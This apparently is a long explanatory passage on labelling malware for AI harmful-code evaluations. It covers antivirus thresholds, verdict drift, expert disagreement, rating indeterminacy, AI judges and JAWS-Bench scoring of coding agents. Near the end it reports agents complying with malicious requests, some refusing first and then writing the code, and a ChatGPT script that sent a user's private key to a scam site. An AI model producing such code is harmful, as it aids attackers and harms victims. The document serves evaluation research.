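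The best fixed threshold varied widely between older and newer apps. On the training apps, it was between 10 and 13 engines, depending on the scan date. These apps were mostly old and easy to tell apart, since about 26 engines on average flagged each malicious app and none had flagged the harmless ones when the researchers selected them. The same thresholds worked badly on apps developed in 2019, because few engines had recognised the new malware yet. For these newer apps, thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than thresholds of one engine or 50% of engines.

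Maat's more successful versions used the verdicts of all the engines or of a subset that the system selected. They were trained on reports from 2018, and when Salem and colleagues tested them between July and November 2019, they generally performed close to the best possible threshold. Matching that threshold is useful, even without beating it, because a researcher would not have known it in advance. But the test set contained only ten malicious apps, which is very few for comparing methods.

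Learned rules can also produce correct labels for reasons unrelated to what an app does. In one version of Maat, a tree correctly labelled some new apps as malicious because an engine called Babable was missing from their reports. That rule could fail as soon as VirusTotal put the engine back. The versions that used extra information from the reports, such as an app's age and the permissions it requested, generally did much worse on the new apps.

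### The case for four flags

Some recent datasets still use a fixed threshold. *MH-1M*, the collection of 1.34 million Android apps, recommends labelling an app as malware if at least four engines flag it. The recommendation comes from an earlier experiment in which the same research group made eight versions of a dataset, with thresholds from one to eight, and trained a malware classifier on each. A threshold of four gave the best results overall. Higher thresholds made the labels more trustworthy but greatly reduced recall.

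This is limited support, because the researchers did not check the labels against apps of known status. A classifier can do well because its labels are easy to predict, even if they are wrong. For example, it could score perfectly on a dataset that labels every app that uses the camera as malware.

*Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) describes a more obvious form of the same problem. If a researcher has no reliable reference labels and treats those from a threshold of four as correct, four will be the only threshold that reproduces them exactly, because the researcher assumed it was correct from the start.

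*Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) also uses a threshold of four, "following the majority of literature". But in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, only nine papers used a threshold between two and four, while 50 required just one flag. Practice may have changed since 2018, but a threshold can be popular without being accurate. The best evidence for four comes from the hand-labelled apps from 2019, on which thresholds of three and four did well, but it covers only new Android apps.

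A threshold also doesn't settle what counts as malware. Of the 119,094 apps that MH-1M labels as malware, 59,065, or about half, are adware. A researcher who doesn't consider adware malicious would have to remove them, no matter how many engines flagged them.

### Choosing a threshold for the purpose

The right threshold depends partly on the files. Two flags may be enough for ordinary programs but far too few for disguised ones, and old malware usually has many more flags than new malware. For code a model has just written, an evaluator could have experts label a random sample of about 100 programs and test several thresholds against their labels. The sample would need enough malicious and harmless programs, including harmless ones that resemble malware.

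It also depends on which error costs more. If a false alarm costs F and a missed malicious file costs M, the cheapest rule is to label a file malicious when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

F / (F + M)

The probability cut-off is 10% if missing malware is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 90% if the reverse is true. A count of flags is not a probability, so an evaluator needs reference labels to find out how many flags correspond to the chosen cut-off. A weighted model produces a probability, but as the six-engine example showed, it may be much too close to 0 or 1.

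Someone collecting malicious programs to test a grader might want a high threshold, because harmless programs in the collection would make a good grader look bad. Someone screening a model's output before release would probably prefer a low threshold and have a person check for false alarms. An evaluator publishing a success rate could report it at several thresholds. If 30% of a model's programs count as malicious at a threshold of two and 28% at a threshold of ten, the choice hardly matters. If the second figure is 5%, readers need to know which threshold the evaluator used and why.

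## Choosing when to label, since verdicts change

A threshold turns one day's verdicts into a label, but an engine may give the same file a different verdict the next day. This is label drift, a change over time in the verdicts on a file that has not itself changed. For example, these are the verdicts that an engine called AegisLab gave one Windows file on the first fourteen days of November 2018, where 1 means malicious and 0 means not flagged:

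0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 1 0

The AegisLab engine changed its verdict on one file ten times in two weeks. A researcher who relied on this engine alone would have labeled the file harmless on 3 November and malware on 4 November.

Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers and found that 104 relied on a single scan, so most researchers would not have noticed that verdicts change. A few of the others waited before using the verdicts, from ten days to more than two years.

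### Two and a half million changes

The AegisLab sequence comes from the daily scans of 14,423 Windows files described earlier. Over 396 days, the engines changed their verdicts 2,571,809 times. That is less than 1% of all the daily verdicts, but because 65 engines scanned each file, the files with any changes averaged 196 each. Nearly half of the files had fewer than ten changes, and one had 1,054.

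More than two-thirds of the changes (1,760,484) belonged to brief reversals, in which an engine changes its verdict and then changes it back. Zhu and colleagues call these "hazards", a term for momentary glitches in electronic circuits. Over 90% of the reversals ended within a day, but the longest run of switching back and forth lasted 19 days. Every engine except Avast-Mobile changed some verdicts, and three engines (AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE) made over a third of the changes.

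Brief reversals affect many files that look clean at first. On the first day, 7,226 files had no flags, but only 1,352 of them stayed unflagged throughout the study. Ignoring brief reversals raises that number to 5,289. A single flag on a single day is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious.

A smaller check on 2,071 new Android apps found the same pattern. Over 46 days the engines changed their verdicts 16,453 times, and 61% of the changes were brief reversals. But the engines that changed most were different, and Microsoft alone made 41% of the changes.

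### Why engines change their verdicts

VirusTotal's reports give the date of each engine's last update and usually its version number. Zhu and colleagues compared these details before and after each change:

| What the two reports show | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| The engine had been updated between the scans | 67% |
| The scans used copies of the engine at different stages of updating | 3% |
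| The update date and version were the same | 15% |
| Some of these details were missing | 15% |

Updates probably caused fewer than 67% of the changes. VirusTotal's engines update so often that many unchanged verdicts must also have followed an update. In most of these cases the version number stayed the same, so a researcher who records only the version would miss the update.

The second row arises because VirusTotal runs copies of each engine on many machines, which do not all update at once. On the 175th day of the study, CrowdStrike's engine briefly reversed its verdicts on 3,739 files. For most of them, that day's scan used a copy updated in 2019, while the scans on the days before and after used copies last updated in 2018.

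In the 15% of cases with no visible cause, the same version of an engine, with the same update date, gave the same file two different verdicts. Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for this, and found that repeating the query to VirusTotal rarely helped.

### Waiting for the verdicts to settle

A researcher can't get stable labels just by waiting for engines to learn about new malware, because engines also change their verdicts for other reasons. To test whether waiting helps, Zhu and colleagues counted the files on which no engine changed its verdict from a given day until the end of the study. The share was 9.37% whether they counted from the first day or the fiftieth, and these were the 1,352 files that no engine ever flagged. The share hardly moved until day 176, when it jumped to 20%, but only because CrowdStrike's glitch had ended. It rose again near the end of the study, when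 few days were left in which a verdict could change.

This is a strict test, since one change by one engine out of 65 makes a file count as unsettled. The share of files settled from the first day was 43% without the 15 most changeable engines and 88% with only the five steadiest, but one of those five, Avast-Mobile, never flagged anything.

Waiting can still make the verdicts more accurate. In the test on newly disguised ransomware, the engines caught more of it after about three months than on the first day, while their false positives hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues say that rescanning for months has little benefit. That seems right if the aim is for every engine's verdict to stop changing, but less so for catching new malware.

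Researchers disagree on how long to wait. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that labels settle within four weeks. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) excluded files from after December 2021, on the grounds that malware labels become stable after about a year. Neither period would have been long enough for all 65 engines to settle. But a label that combines their verdicts can be much steadier, because it does not depend on every engine.

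### The effect on combined labels

Zhu and colleagues applied different thresholds to each day's verdicts and checked whether each file kept the same label for all 396 days:

| Flags required | Always malicious | Always harmless | Malicious on some days, harmless on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 9.4% | 41.6% |
| 2 | 48.6% | 48.4% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 16.5% | 53.3% | 30.2% |

A file's label changes only when its number of flags crosses the threshold, so a threshold is unstable if many files have counts close to it. About half of the files started with no flags, and one stray flag was enough to label any of them malware at a threshold of one. Two stray flags on the same day are much less likely. A threshold of 40 is presumably unstable because of malicious files that about 40 engines recognise. If a file's count moves between 38 and 42, its label changes at a threshold of 40 but not at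 ten.

Any threshold from 2 to 31 flags kept the share of files with changing labels below 10%. At a threshold of 50, the share was 45%. The most common rule in the survey, requiring a single flag, was among the least stable. Ignoring brief reversals cut its share from 41.6% to 14.3%, which is still far higher than the share when two flags are required.

A single flag works much better when it has to come from one of the nine engines that earlier papers treated as trustworthy. Only 1.8% of labels then changed, even though some of the nine, such as F-Secure, often changed their verdicts. If one engine withdraws its flag while another keeps or adds one, the combined label stays the same.

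The stable labels could still be wrong, since a rule that called every file harmless would also be perfectly stable. When a file in the main collection was labeled malicious on some days and harmless on others, nobody knows which label was right. Rescanning may not correct a stable mistake. For example, the Gigabud samples in *AndroTruth* that no engine flagged would count as harmless at every threshold until at least one vendor detected them.

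### Old Android apps with new verdicts

The stability figures come from Windows files that all first appeared on one day in 2018. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) revisited the subject with a far larger collection. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset of just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. It labels an app malware if at least four engines flagged it and harmless if none did, and leaves out apps with one to three flags.

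The flag counts came from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps. Haque and colleagues compared these stored counts with VirusTotal's current ones for all 369,906 malicious apps. The percentages below are calculated from their yearly totals:

| Year of app | More flags than before | Same number | Fewer flags | Now labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 91.1% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
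| 2017 | 36.4% | 10.3% | 48.2% | 5.19% |
| 2018 | 44.6% | 13.2% | 39.0% | 3.16% |
| 2022 | 25.1% | 66.2% | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| All years | 53.0% | 30.3% | 15.9% | 0.81% |

The flag count had changed for about 70% of the apps, but only 2,985 had been relabelled from malicious to harmless. This fits the finding that engines can change their verdicts often without affecting many combined labels. Nearly four-fifths of the relabelled apps date from 2017 or 2018. Age alone cannot explain this, because hardly any of the older apps from 2013 were relabelled harmless.

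Haque and colleagues warn that fixed labels can quickly become obsolete. The 0.81% figure probably understates the problem. LAMDA counts an app as harmless only if it has no flags, so the table would list an app that fell from four flags to three as having fewer flags, even though it would no longer qualify as malware. Nearly 45,000 of the malicious apps, or 12%, had exactly four flags in the stored records and could lose their label if a single engine withdrew its flag. The comparison also covers only apps that started as malware, so it does not show how many of the 638,475 harmless apps have since gained flags, which is the more likely error when someone labels new files too early.

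### Labelling in two steps

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, designed their labelling schedule to catch that error. Their dataset has more than 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They labelled the files as follows:

1. They collected VirusTotal's report on each file within 24 hours of its first submission.
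2. They made sure that every file they suspected was harmless had another scan at least 30 days after its first submission, requesting the scan themselves if necessary.
3. They collected the latest report at least 90 days after the first submission.
4. They labelled a file harmless if no engine flagged it in the latest scan, and malicious if at least five engines with no known connection did. They discarded everything in between.

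The requirement that the five engines be unconnected deals with the problem of redundant votes described earlier.

Joyce and colleagues compared the early and late reports to build a separate "challenge set" of 6,315 files that no engine flagged at first but at least five unconnected engines flagged in a rescan 30 or more days later. If they had used only the first report and treated "undetected" as harmless, they would have labelled all of these files harmless. The count does not measure how common such files are, because they limited how many ordinary files they took each week but collected files for the challenge set from the whole period.

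Joyce and colleagues guaranteed a later scan only for files that looked harmless, so a file wrongly flagged as malicious on the first day could keep that label if nobody rescanned it. Requiring five unconnected engines to flag a file makes this less likely.

### Published advice on timing

Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to identify brief reversals. If an engine's middle verdict differs from the other two, the researcher can discard it. Most reversals last only a day, so this works for them, but it fails when an engine switches back and forth for longer. AegisLab's verdicts on one file were 1, 0, 1 on 4, 5 and 6 November, so a researcher would discard the 0 and call the file malicious. Someone who started a day later would get 0, 1, 0 and call it harmless. An engine that keeps switching like this is better left out for that file.

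The date of the scan matters as much as the number of scans. VirusTotal does not routinely rescan the files it holds, so a report downloaded today may be years old. The second loan calculator app mentioned earlier had last been scanned in 2013, when no engine flagged it, and a published dataset included it as a harmless app. When Salem and colleagues had it rescanned in 2018, 17 engines flagged it. Six months later, ten did. A researcher who requested the app's report just before the 2018 rescan would have received the five-year-old result. EMBER2024's records avoid this confusion by giving the dates of both a file's first submission and its latest scan.

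Researchers should also keep each engine's verdict, because a combined label doesn't let anyone try another threshold or leave out an unreliable engine. EMBER2024 records the proportion of engines that flagged each file, which is enough to change the threshold but not the choice of engines. Individual verdicts take little storage. The collection that Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* holds a year's daily verdicts on more than 14,000 files in a 2.9-gigabyte download. Old verdicts can be impossible to recover later. Salem and colleagues tried to obtain earlier reports on their apps and found that academic licences did not allow it.

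The names that engines give to malware are worth saving too. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* found that tools that infer an app's malware family from these names also give different answers over time.

Anyone reusing an old dataset should rescan its files and relabel them. Salem and colleagues recommend doing this whenever someone trains or tests a new malware detector, and updating the labelling method as well as the verdicts. They found that the accuracy of fixed thresholds varied noticeably within four months, especially on recently developed apps. Researchers who relabel a dataset should keep the old labels alongside the new ones, so that others can tell whether a change in a detector's score came from the detector or the labels.

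### Code that did not exist yesterday

A program a model has just written has no scan history, so the engines can only classify it by its resemblance to known malware or by general signs of danger. Verdicts from the first day are therefore likely to miss more malware than later ones.

An evaluator who has to report before a model's release may not be able to wait 30 or 90 days. A reasonable compromise is to scan on three consecutive days, publish the result as provisional with the dates, and rescan later. If the rate rises from 10% to 18% after 90 days, the first figure was probably too low, and readers should be told. Even the later scan may miss a lot, because vendors learn about ordinary malware partly from attacks on their customers, and a program that has never left a laboratory has not been used in any. The delays that work for ordinary malware may therefore work less well for a model's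 output.

### Comparing evaluations a year apart

Suppose an evaluator scans model A's programs on the day the model writes them, and 20% count as malicious. A year later, the evaluator does the same with model B and gets 26%. Model B may be more willing to write malware, or the engines may have become better at detecting it. The set of engines has probably changed too. During the thirteen months of Zhu and colleagues' main study, nine engines joined VirusTotal and four left.

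The obvious solution is to rescan model A's old programs alongside model B's new ones. All of them then face the same engines, but the vendors have had a year to learn about A's programs and no time to learn about B's. If A's rate has risen to 30%, this does not show that A was the more dangerous model. The fairest comparison is to have model A write a new set of programs from the same requests:

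| Comparison | Same engines? | Files equally new? |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's original first-day verdicts | No | Yes |
| A's old programs and B's new ones, scanned today | Yes | No |
| New programs from both models, scanned today | Yes | Yes |

If model A is no longer available, the evaluator can report the first two comparisons. The extra year will usually make A's old programs easier to detect, so if B's rate is still higher than A's rescanned rate, the timing of the scans is unlikely to explain the difference.

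A similar problem can arise when an AI judge grades the answers. A company may update the judge between two evaluations, and some judges may grade the same answer differently on different runs. If evaluators save the models' answers, they can use one version of the judge to grade the answers from both evaluations. This is easier than comparing antivirus scans, because an answer can stay in a private file for a year without affecting the judge.

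## Using human experts and handling their disagreements

Antivirus verdicts vary by vendor and date, so researchers who want a more consistent standard usually rely on human analysts. But analysts also make mistakes, and they disagree with one another for some of the same reasons that antivirus verdicts differ.

### Thirty-eight experts and twenty files

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification*, Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can tell malware from harmless programs. They built an online game with 20 Windows files. Eleven were malicious, including ransomware, spyware and a remote-access trojan. Nine were harmless, including the remote-support program TeamViewer and a Google Chrome installer. The players were 38 experts, most of them from industry, and 72 novices, students with some training in malware analysis but zero years of experience.

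Players worked from reports and never handled the files. Each round began with a blank report, and the player could add up to 15 kinds of evidence, such as the network addresses the program had contacted or the files it had changed. Players lost a point for each addition unless it turned out to be empty, and they had an hour for all 20 files. This let the researchers record which evidence people wanted and how much they needed before deciding.

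| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct, out of 20 | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| Lowest and highest scores | 13 and 19 | 8 and 19 |
| Average time | 29 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Average number of pieces of evidence used | 82 | 82 |

Nobody classified all 20 files correctly. The five experts with at least ten years' experience each made two or three mistakes, slightly fewer than the expert average of four, but the researchers found no significant correlation between years of experience and results. On average, experts misjudged 15% of the malicious files and 26% of the harmless ones.

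More than 60% of the experts misjudged each of three files. One was a malicious program that infects other files. Another was a component of the video game Fallout 4; games, like malware, often disguise their code. The third was a harmless tool for keyboard shortcuts, which has to intercept keystrokes as a keylogger does. A majority vote of several experts would make a wrong answer on such files more likely, as it does with engines that miss most malware.

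The experts also had trouble telling which of their answers were wrong. Afterwards, 49% of them reported doubts about fewer answers than they had gotten wrong, so they must have felt sure of some wrong answers. An evaluator who rechecks only the items that raters mark as doubtful will miss these mistakes.

Experts and novices most often asked for the same five kinds of evidence: network activity, antivirus results, running processes, changes to files, and the program's digital signature. Experts interpreted it better and faster, spending an average of 11 seconds on each new piece of evidence, compared with 20 for novices.

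The researchers removed the antivirus results from 16 of the reports and deliberately left misleading ones in two. One report showed five engines flagging a harmless program that measures disk use. Of the players who looked at those verdicts, 23 of 28 experts still classified the program correctly, but only 20 of 61 novices did. The verdicts influenced even some experts, so people who supply reference labels for checking antivirus engines should not see the engines' verdicts before labeling.

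Aonzo and colleagues also trained two machine-learning classifiers. With all the evidence, the classifiers scored about as well as an average expert, but with only the evidence that experts had chosen to look at, they did worse than random guessing. They relied largely on properties of the file, while experts preferred to see what the program did. An automated labeller can therefore match experts' accuracy without using the same evidence, and it may mislabel different files than experts do.

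The experts' 80% accuracy reflects quick decisions on a set that included deliberately difficult files. Players lost points for being thorough and could not look anything up. Careful analysis should be more accurate, but it is slow. *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) cites an average of ten hours to analyse one new malware sample fully. At that rate, 100 programs would take one analyst 1,000 hours. Source code written by a model should be quicker to check, because much of the work on real malware is reconstructing what its author has hidden.

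### How often analysts agree

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports a much larger review of packages from npm, a public registry where programmers share JavaScript code. Three security experts with PhDs independently reviewed 7,787 package versions that existing datasets listed as malicious, and kept a label only if at least two of them agreed with it. They rejected the label for 1,367 versions, or 18%. An evaluator who trusted the original lists would have penalised a detector for correctly not flagging any of these.

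All three experts agreed on 97.4% of the packages, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.78. These figures are inconsistent. The first implies that pairs of experts agreed on 98.3% of packages on average. With 18% of packages rejected, they would agree on about 71% by chance, so the kappa should be about 0.94. Either one of the figures is wrong or the kappa covers a different set of labels.

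The review took about 287 expert-hours, or roughly 44 seconds per expert for each package. It was this fast because two scanning tools located the sensitive operations, such as those that use private data, and the experts judged the intent of the code only at those points. If the tools overlooked something, all three experts would probably miss it, and their agreement would not drop.

Agreement can be much lower when the question calls for more interpretation. In *An Empirical Study on Using Large Language Models* (2023), pairs of analysts, nearly all of them students, read articles about software supply chain attacks. They had trained together until they agreed consistently, but their kappa on the impacts of each attack was only 0.34. The researchers therefore accepted either analyst's answer as correct. This respects both opinions but makes the test easier, because a model has two chances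 to match.

### Labels from published reports

Researchers can collect labels from reports that security companies have already published instead of paying for new analysis. Joyce and colleagues went through thousands of reports that 14 organisations published between 2016 and early 2021. They kept the 644 that were free, included a detailed technical analysis and gave a way to identify each file. From these they assembled 3,095 Windows files in 454 malware families.

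*AndroTruth* applies a similar method to Android. Its 8,172 samples come from 276 reports and blog posts, published between 2016 and November 2025, and belong to 187 families. Two tools that infer family names from antivirus engines' output, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, both named a family for 7,243 of the samples. For a quarter of these, the tools agreed with each other but not with the experts. Some of these conflicts may be about where one family ends and another begins. For example, both tools often assigned samples of Godfather, a banking trojan, to Cerberus, the older family from which it descends.

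The reports are not fully independent of the engines either, because the analysts who write them may use antivirus tools or be influenced by them. Reports can also contradict one another. A Kaspersky report and an IBM report put the same file in different families, and the researchers could not determine which was right.

Companies write about threats they consider important, so selecting by published report also determines which malware gets into the dataset. Nearly a third of the files in *MOTIF* come from groups associated with targeted attacks, and few are adware. Adware makes up about 3% of *AndroTruth*'s samples, compared with about half of the apps labeled as malware in MH-1M, the much larger Android dataset. Joyce and colleagues also left out files without a clear family label, and did not treat legitimate tools that criminals misuse, such as the penetration-testing program Metasploit,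 as malware families.

An evaluator could use either dataset to check how much known malware a cheaper labeller misses. Neither can measure false positives, because neither contains harmless programs. They are also poor tests of borderline cases, since dual-use tools and adware are mostly missing.

### Five raters, split three to two

Experts hired by an evaluator will sometimes disagree. Suppose someone asks a model for a program to monitor a company's laptops, and the model writes one that sends the company a screenshot every minute without telling the user. Three experts label the program malicious and two label it harmless.

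A majority vote labels a program malicious when more than half of the raters call it malicious. The npm study used this rule with three experts, and *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* used it with five AI raters. The rule is easy to apply and, with two options and an odd number of raters, always produces a label. But the label doesn't show whether the raters were split or unanimous, and a different panel could easily have produced a different label. If 60% of all qualified raters would call a program malicious, about a third of randomly chosen panels of five would label it harmless.

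The raters could instead discuss the program. This works well if somebody has missed a fact. For example, the two who chose "harmless" may not have noticed that the program hides itself, and may change their minds when they see it. But if they think the employer's permission is enough to make the program harmless, the disagreement is about definitions, and the outcome may depend on who is most senior or most stubborn.

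Adjudication settles disagreements between reviewers by having another person decide. For *MalGuard* (2025), a system that detects malicious Python packages, two of the researchers separately reviewed the 144 packages it flagged. An outside expert with at least five years' experience then reviewed the suspicious ones, including any on which the two had disagreed. The reviewers confirmed 113 packages as malicious. The other 31 were 25 test demonstrations and six pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. An adjudicator can apply one definition consistently to cases like these, but the labels then depend heavily on that person's definition.

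After discussion or adjudication, readers can't see how the experts originally split unless the researchers publish the first votes. The researchers should also calculate kappa from those votes, because raters who have talked until they agree will have a kappa of 1 however much they disagreed at first.

Another option is to leave disputed programs out. *AndroTruth* dropped only four samples because of conflicting reports, which can hardly have affected its results. Dropping many items can make a method look far better than it is. Joyce and colleagues tested how well a majority vote of antivirus engines identified the malware families in their dataset. The vote was right for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and produced no majority for 1,198. Discarding the files without a majority, as researchers commonly do, gives an accuracy of 62%, compared with 38% over all the files. An evaluator who excludes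 disputed items should at least say how many there were. In a harmful-code evaluation, these items are likely to be dual-use programs, so excluding them may remove the hardest part of the test.

Keeping the distribution of votes avoids this. The monitoring program is labeled "60% malicious" and counts as 0.6 of a malicious program in any overall rate. Readers can see that the raters disagreed. But five votes are a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of all qualified raters who would call the program malicious runs from about 15% to 95%.

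The last method gives more weight to reliable raters. Suppose each of the three who chose "malicious" is right 70% of the time, and each of the two who chose "harmless" is right 90% of the time. If the program was equally likely to be either beforehand, and the raters make their mistakes independently, the odds that it is malicious are

(0.7 / 0.3)³ × (0.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 0.16

The probability that the code is harmful is about 14%, so it is labeled "harmless" even though most of the experts called it harmful. If all five experts were right 80% of the time, the probability would be 80%.

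It is hard to tell how reliable each rater is. A statistical model can estimate this from the votes alone, as with antivirus engines, but it tends to treat raters who often disagree with the others as unreliable. That would have penalised the experts who were right on the three hardest files in the game, and it would also penalise a rater who correctly applies an unpopular definition. Readers can't see these choices in a single weighted label unless the evaluator publishes the weights and the votes.

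### When one rater would accept either answer

All of these methods start from votes in which each rater picked one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring a single answer already loses information. A rater may think that "malicious" and "harmless" are both reasonable, either because the item lacks context or because the instructions define the property incompletely. They call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike disagreement between raters, it can occur with only one rater.

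Forced to choose, such a rater picks one answer, and nobody can tell that the other seemed equally good. The same three-to-two vote on the monitoring program could come from very different opinions:

| | Accept only "malicious" | Accept only "harmless" | Accept either | Share who accept "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm disagreement | 3 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| Some accept either | 2 | 1 | 2 | 80% |
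| All accept either | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

In the middle row, one of the two flexible raters picked "malicious" and the other picked "harmless". In general,

share who pick "malicious" = a + f × b

where a is the share who accept only "malicious", b is the share who accept either answer, and f is the chance that someone in the second group picks "malicious" when forced. A forced-choice vote reveals only the left-hand side, and many combinations of a, b and f produce the same total. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions cannot be recovered from forced choices unless the instructions tell raters what to do when more than one answer seems right.

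This affects the choice of an AI judge, because evaluators usually pick the one that agrees most often with human labels. Suppose a judge and a human would each rate both "malicious" and "harmless" as reasonable answers for the same items. If the human picks "malicious" for these items and the judge picks "harmless", they will appear to disagree even though they would rate the answers the same way. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a "response set", which is every answer the rater considers reasonable, and comparing those sets instead. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to handle items with two reasonable answers. For example, a company filtering dangerous output might block them all.

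To test how much this matters, the researchers had eight commercial language models rate items in 11 tasks, on properties such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. Each model rated each item ten times with forced choices and with response sets. The researchers then compared the judge that scored best on each measure of agreement with the judge that did best at a practical task. The two practical tasks were deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how common a property is, which is what an attack success rate does.

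In the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 looked like the best judge and Mistral Small the second worst when measured against forced choices. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions. In a task on the fluency of summaries, choosing a judge by one common measure of agreement added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent outputs. An error that large could make a true attack success rate of 20% look like 48%. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, however, a standard kappa led to the same choice of judge as the practical test.

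These results depend on simulated response sets for the human raters, because the existing datasets contained only their forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied the chance that someone who chose, say, "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", using the range they had measured in the AI judges. When this chance was below about 20% to 30%, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. None of the tasks involved malicious code, and newer models have since replaced those used as judges. The study therefore shows that evaluators who rely on forced choices can select the wrong judge, but not how often this happens in harmful-code evaluations. To find out, an evaluator could ask experts for response sets on a sample of dual-use programs. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough to correct most of the problem.

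Guerdan and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to give raters a "maybe" option and tell them exactly when to use it. Young and Moody tried similar options for their prompt bank and dropped them, as described earlier. A clear rule can also remove the problem. If the instructions define monitoring software as malicious whenever the person monitored has not been told about it, all five raters should give the screenshot program the same label.

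### The case for a single label

Developers need a rule for turning a label such as "60% malicious" into a decision, because the model has to answer a request or decline it, and the company has to release the model or hold it back. Developers also need to compare models, so they must apply the same rule to each one.

These are good reasons to produce a single label, but evaluators can do so after collecting the full range of opinions. Guerdan and colleagues also reduce their response sets to yes-or-no decisions, using a threshold that suits the task. For example, suppose five raters check 100 programs. All five call 20 of them malicious, three of the five call another ten malicious, two of the five call a further ten malicious, and nobody objects to the remaining 60. The reported rate depends on the rule:

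| Rule for calling a program malicious | Rate |
|---|---|
| All five raters agree | 20% |
| At least three agree | 30% |
| At least two agree | 40% |

A developer could choose the middle rule before testing begins and use it for every model. Publishing the individual votes would let someone with a lower tolerance for risk calculate the 40% figure without hiring the raters again.

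## Scoring the code that a model produces

Human experts can label only a sample of what a model writes, because one evaluation may produce thousands of programs. Evaluators score the rest with cheaper evidence, usually one or more of these five kinds:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not refuse | The model was willing to answer | Whether the answer is harmful or works | Many accepted requests produce nothing usable |
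| An antivirus engine flags the code | The code resembles something that the vendor treats as malware | New code that no engine recognises | Programs already known to be malicious pass as clean |
| The code runs on an isolated machine | The code works there, and may have a specific harmful effect | Harm that needs other conditions, and code with an easily fixed error | Missing libraries, timeouts, or no effect from a program known to work |
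| The code contains an item on a list of known threats | The item was on the list that day | Threats that nobody has listed, and harm in the code itself | The list adds the item later |
| A judge reads the code and calls it harmful | The text fits a description of harm | Whether the code works, and facts outside the text | Human reviewers disagree with the judge |

### From acceptance to a program that runs

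One set of outputs can give very different rates depending on the evidence. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, tested coding agents in three settings. In the first, the agent received only a written request. In the second it received a malicious file with a gap to fill, and in the third a malicious project of several files with the body of one function missing. Their benchmark, JAWS-Bench, scores each output in stages. A language model decides whether the agent complied and whether the result is harmful. If it is, an automated checker tests whether the code parses (has no syntax errors) and whether it runs to completion in a container, a sealed-off environment on a computer. An output has to pass each stage to reach the next, and every figure is a share of all requests:

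| Setting | Complied | Harmful | Parsed | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written request only (182) | 60.5% | 57.8% | 52.3% | 27.2% |
| One file (100) | 77.7% | 71.2% | 26.0% | 4.3% |
| Several files (180) | 84.0% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 31.3% |

In the paper's abstract, the last row's "harmful" and "ran" figures are slightly higher, at 75% and 32%. The top row appears to average seven models, while the other two rows average six. Over the same six models, the top row's first figure would be 56% and its last would be 28%.

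Scoring a different stage can even reverse the ranking of two models. On written requests, Llama-3.1-70B complied 74% of the time and Qwen3-235B 51%, so Qwen looks safer. But 34% of requests to Qwen ended in harmful code that ran, compared with 23% for Llama, because Llama's code failed more often. Newer models have replaced both, but the same reversal could happen with any pair of models that differ in skill.

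An agent that fails for lack of skill can also be scored as refusing, because the judge's instructions count an empty workspace or an unfilled gap as a refusal. In about 11% of the single-file runs, the agent never managed to edit the file correctly, and either gave up or put the code in the wrong place. Some of these agents were presumably trying to help, but the benchmark recorded a refusal. Saha and colleagues suggest that weaker models scored lower partly because they struggled to fill the gap.

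In the two settings with files, the judge must also label any code that fills the gap as harmful. This is sensible because a harmless-looking function can complete a malicious program, but it means that the "harmful" column for these settings adds little information to the "complied" column. The "ran" column partly reflects code that the researchers supplied. Someone who already has all but one function of a computer virus gets less help from the model than someone who starts with only a one-sentence request.

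Some agents refused at first and then wrote the code in later steps. Scoring the first reply would have missed this, so Saha and colleagues scored the finished workspace.

### What a successful run proves

JAWS-Bench counted a program as having run if it finished without errors and returned exit code 0, the usual signal of a normal ending. A program can meet this rule without doing any damage, as ransomware could if it found no files to encrypt. A working keylogger would fail a strict reading of the rule because it is supposed to keep running until someone stops it. A program may also crash because the container lacks a library that an attacker's computer would have.

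Code that fails when first run can still do harm once someone repairs it. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) describes a man who asked ChatGPT for a cryptocurrency trading script in November 2024. The script contained syntax errors, which he fixed over several rounds with ChatGPT's help. When it ran, it sent his wallet's private key to a scam website, and he lost about $2,500. A test that ran only the first version would have recorded a failure. This man was a victim, but an attacker can also fix syntax errors, so code that needs a small repair should not count as harmless.

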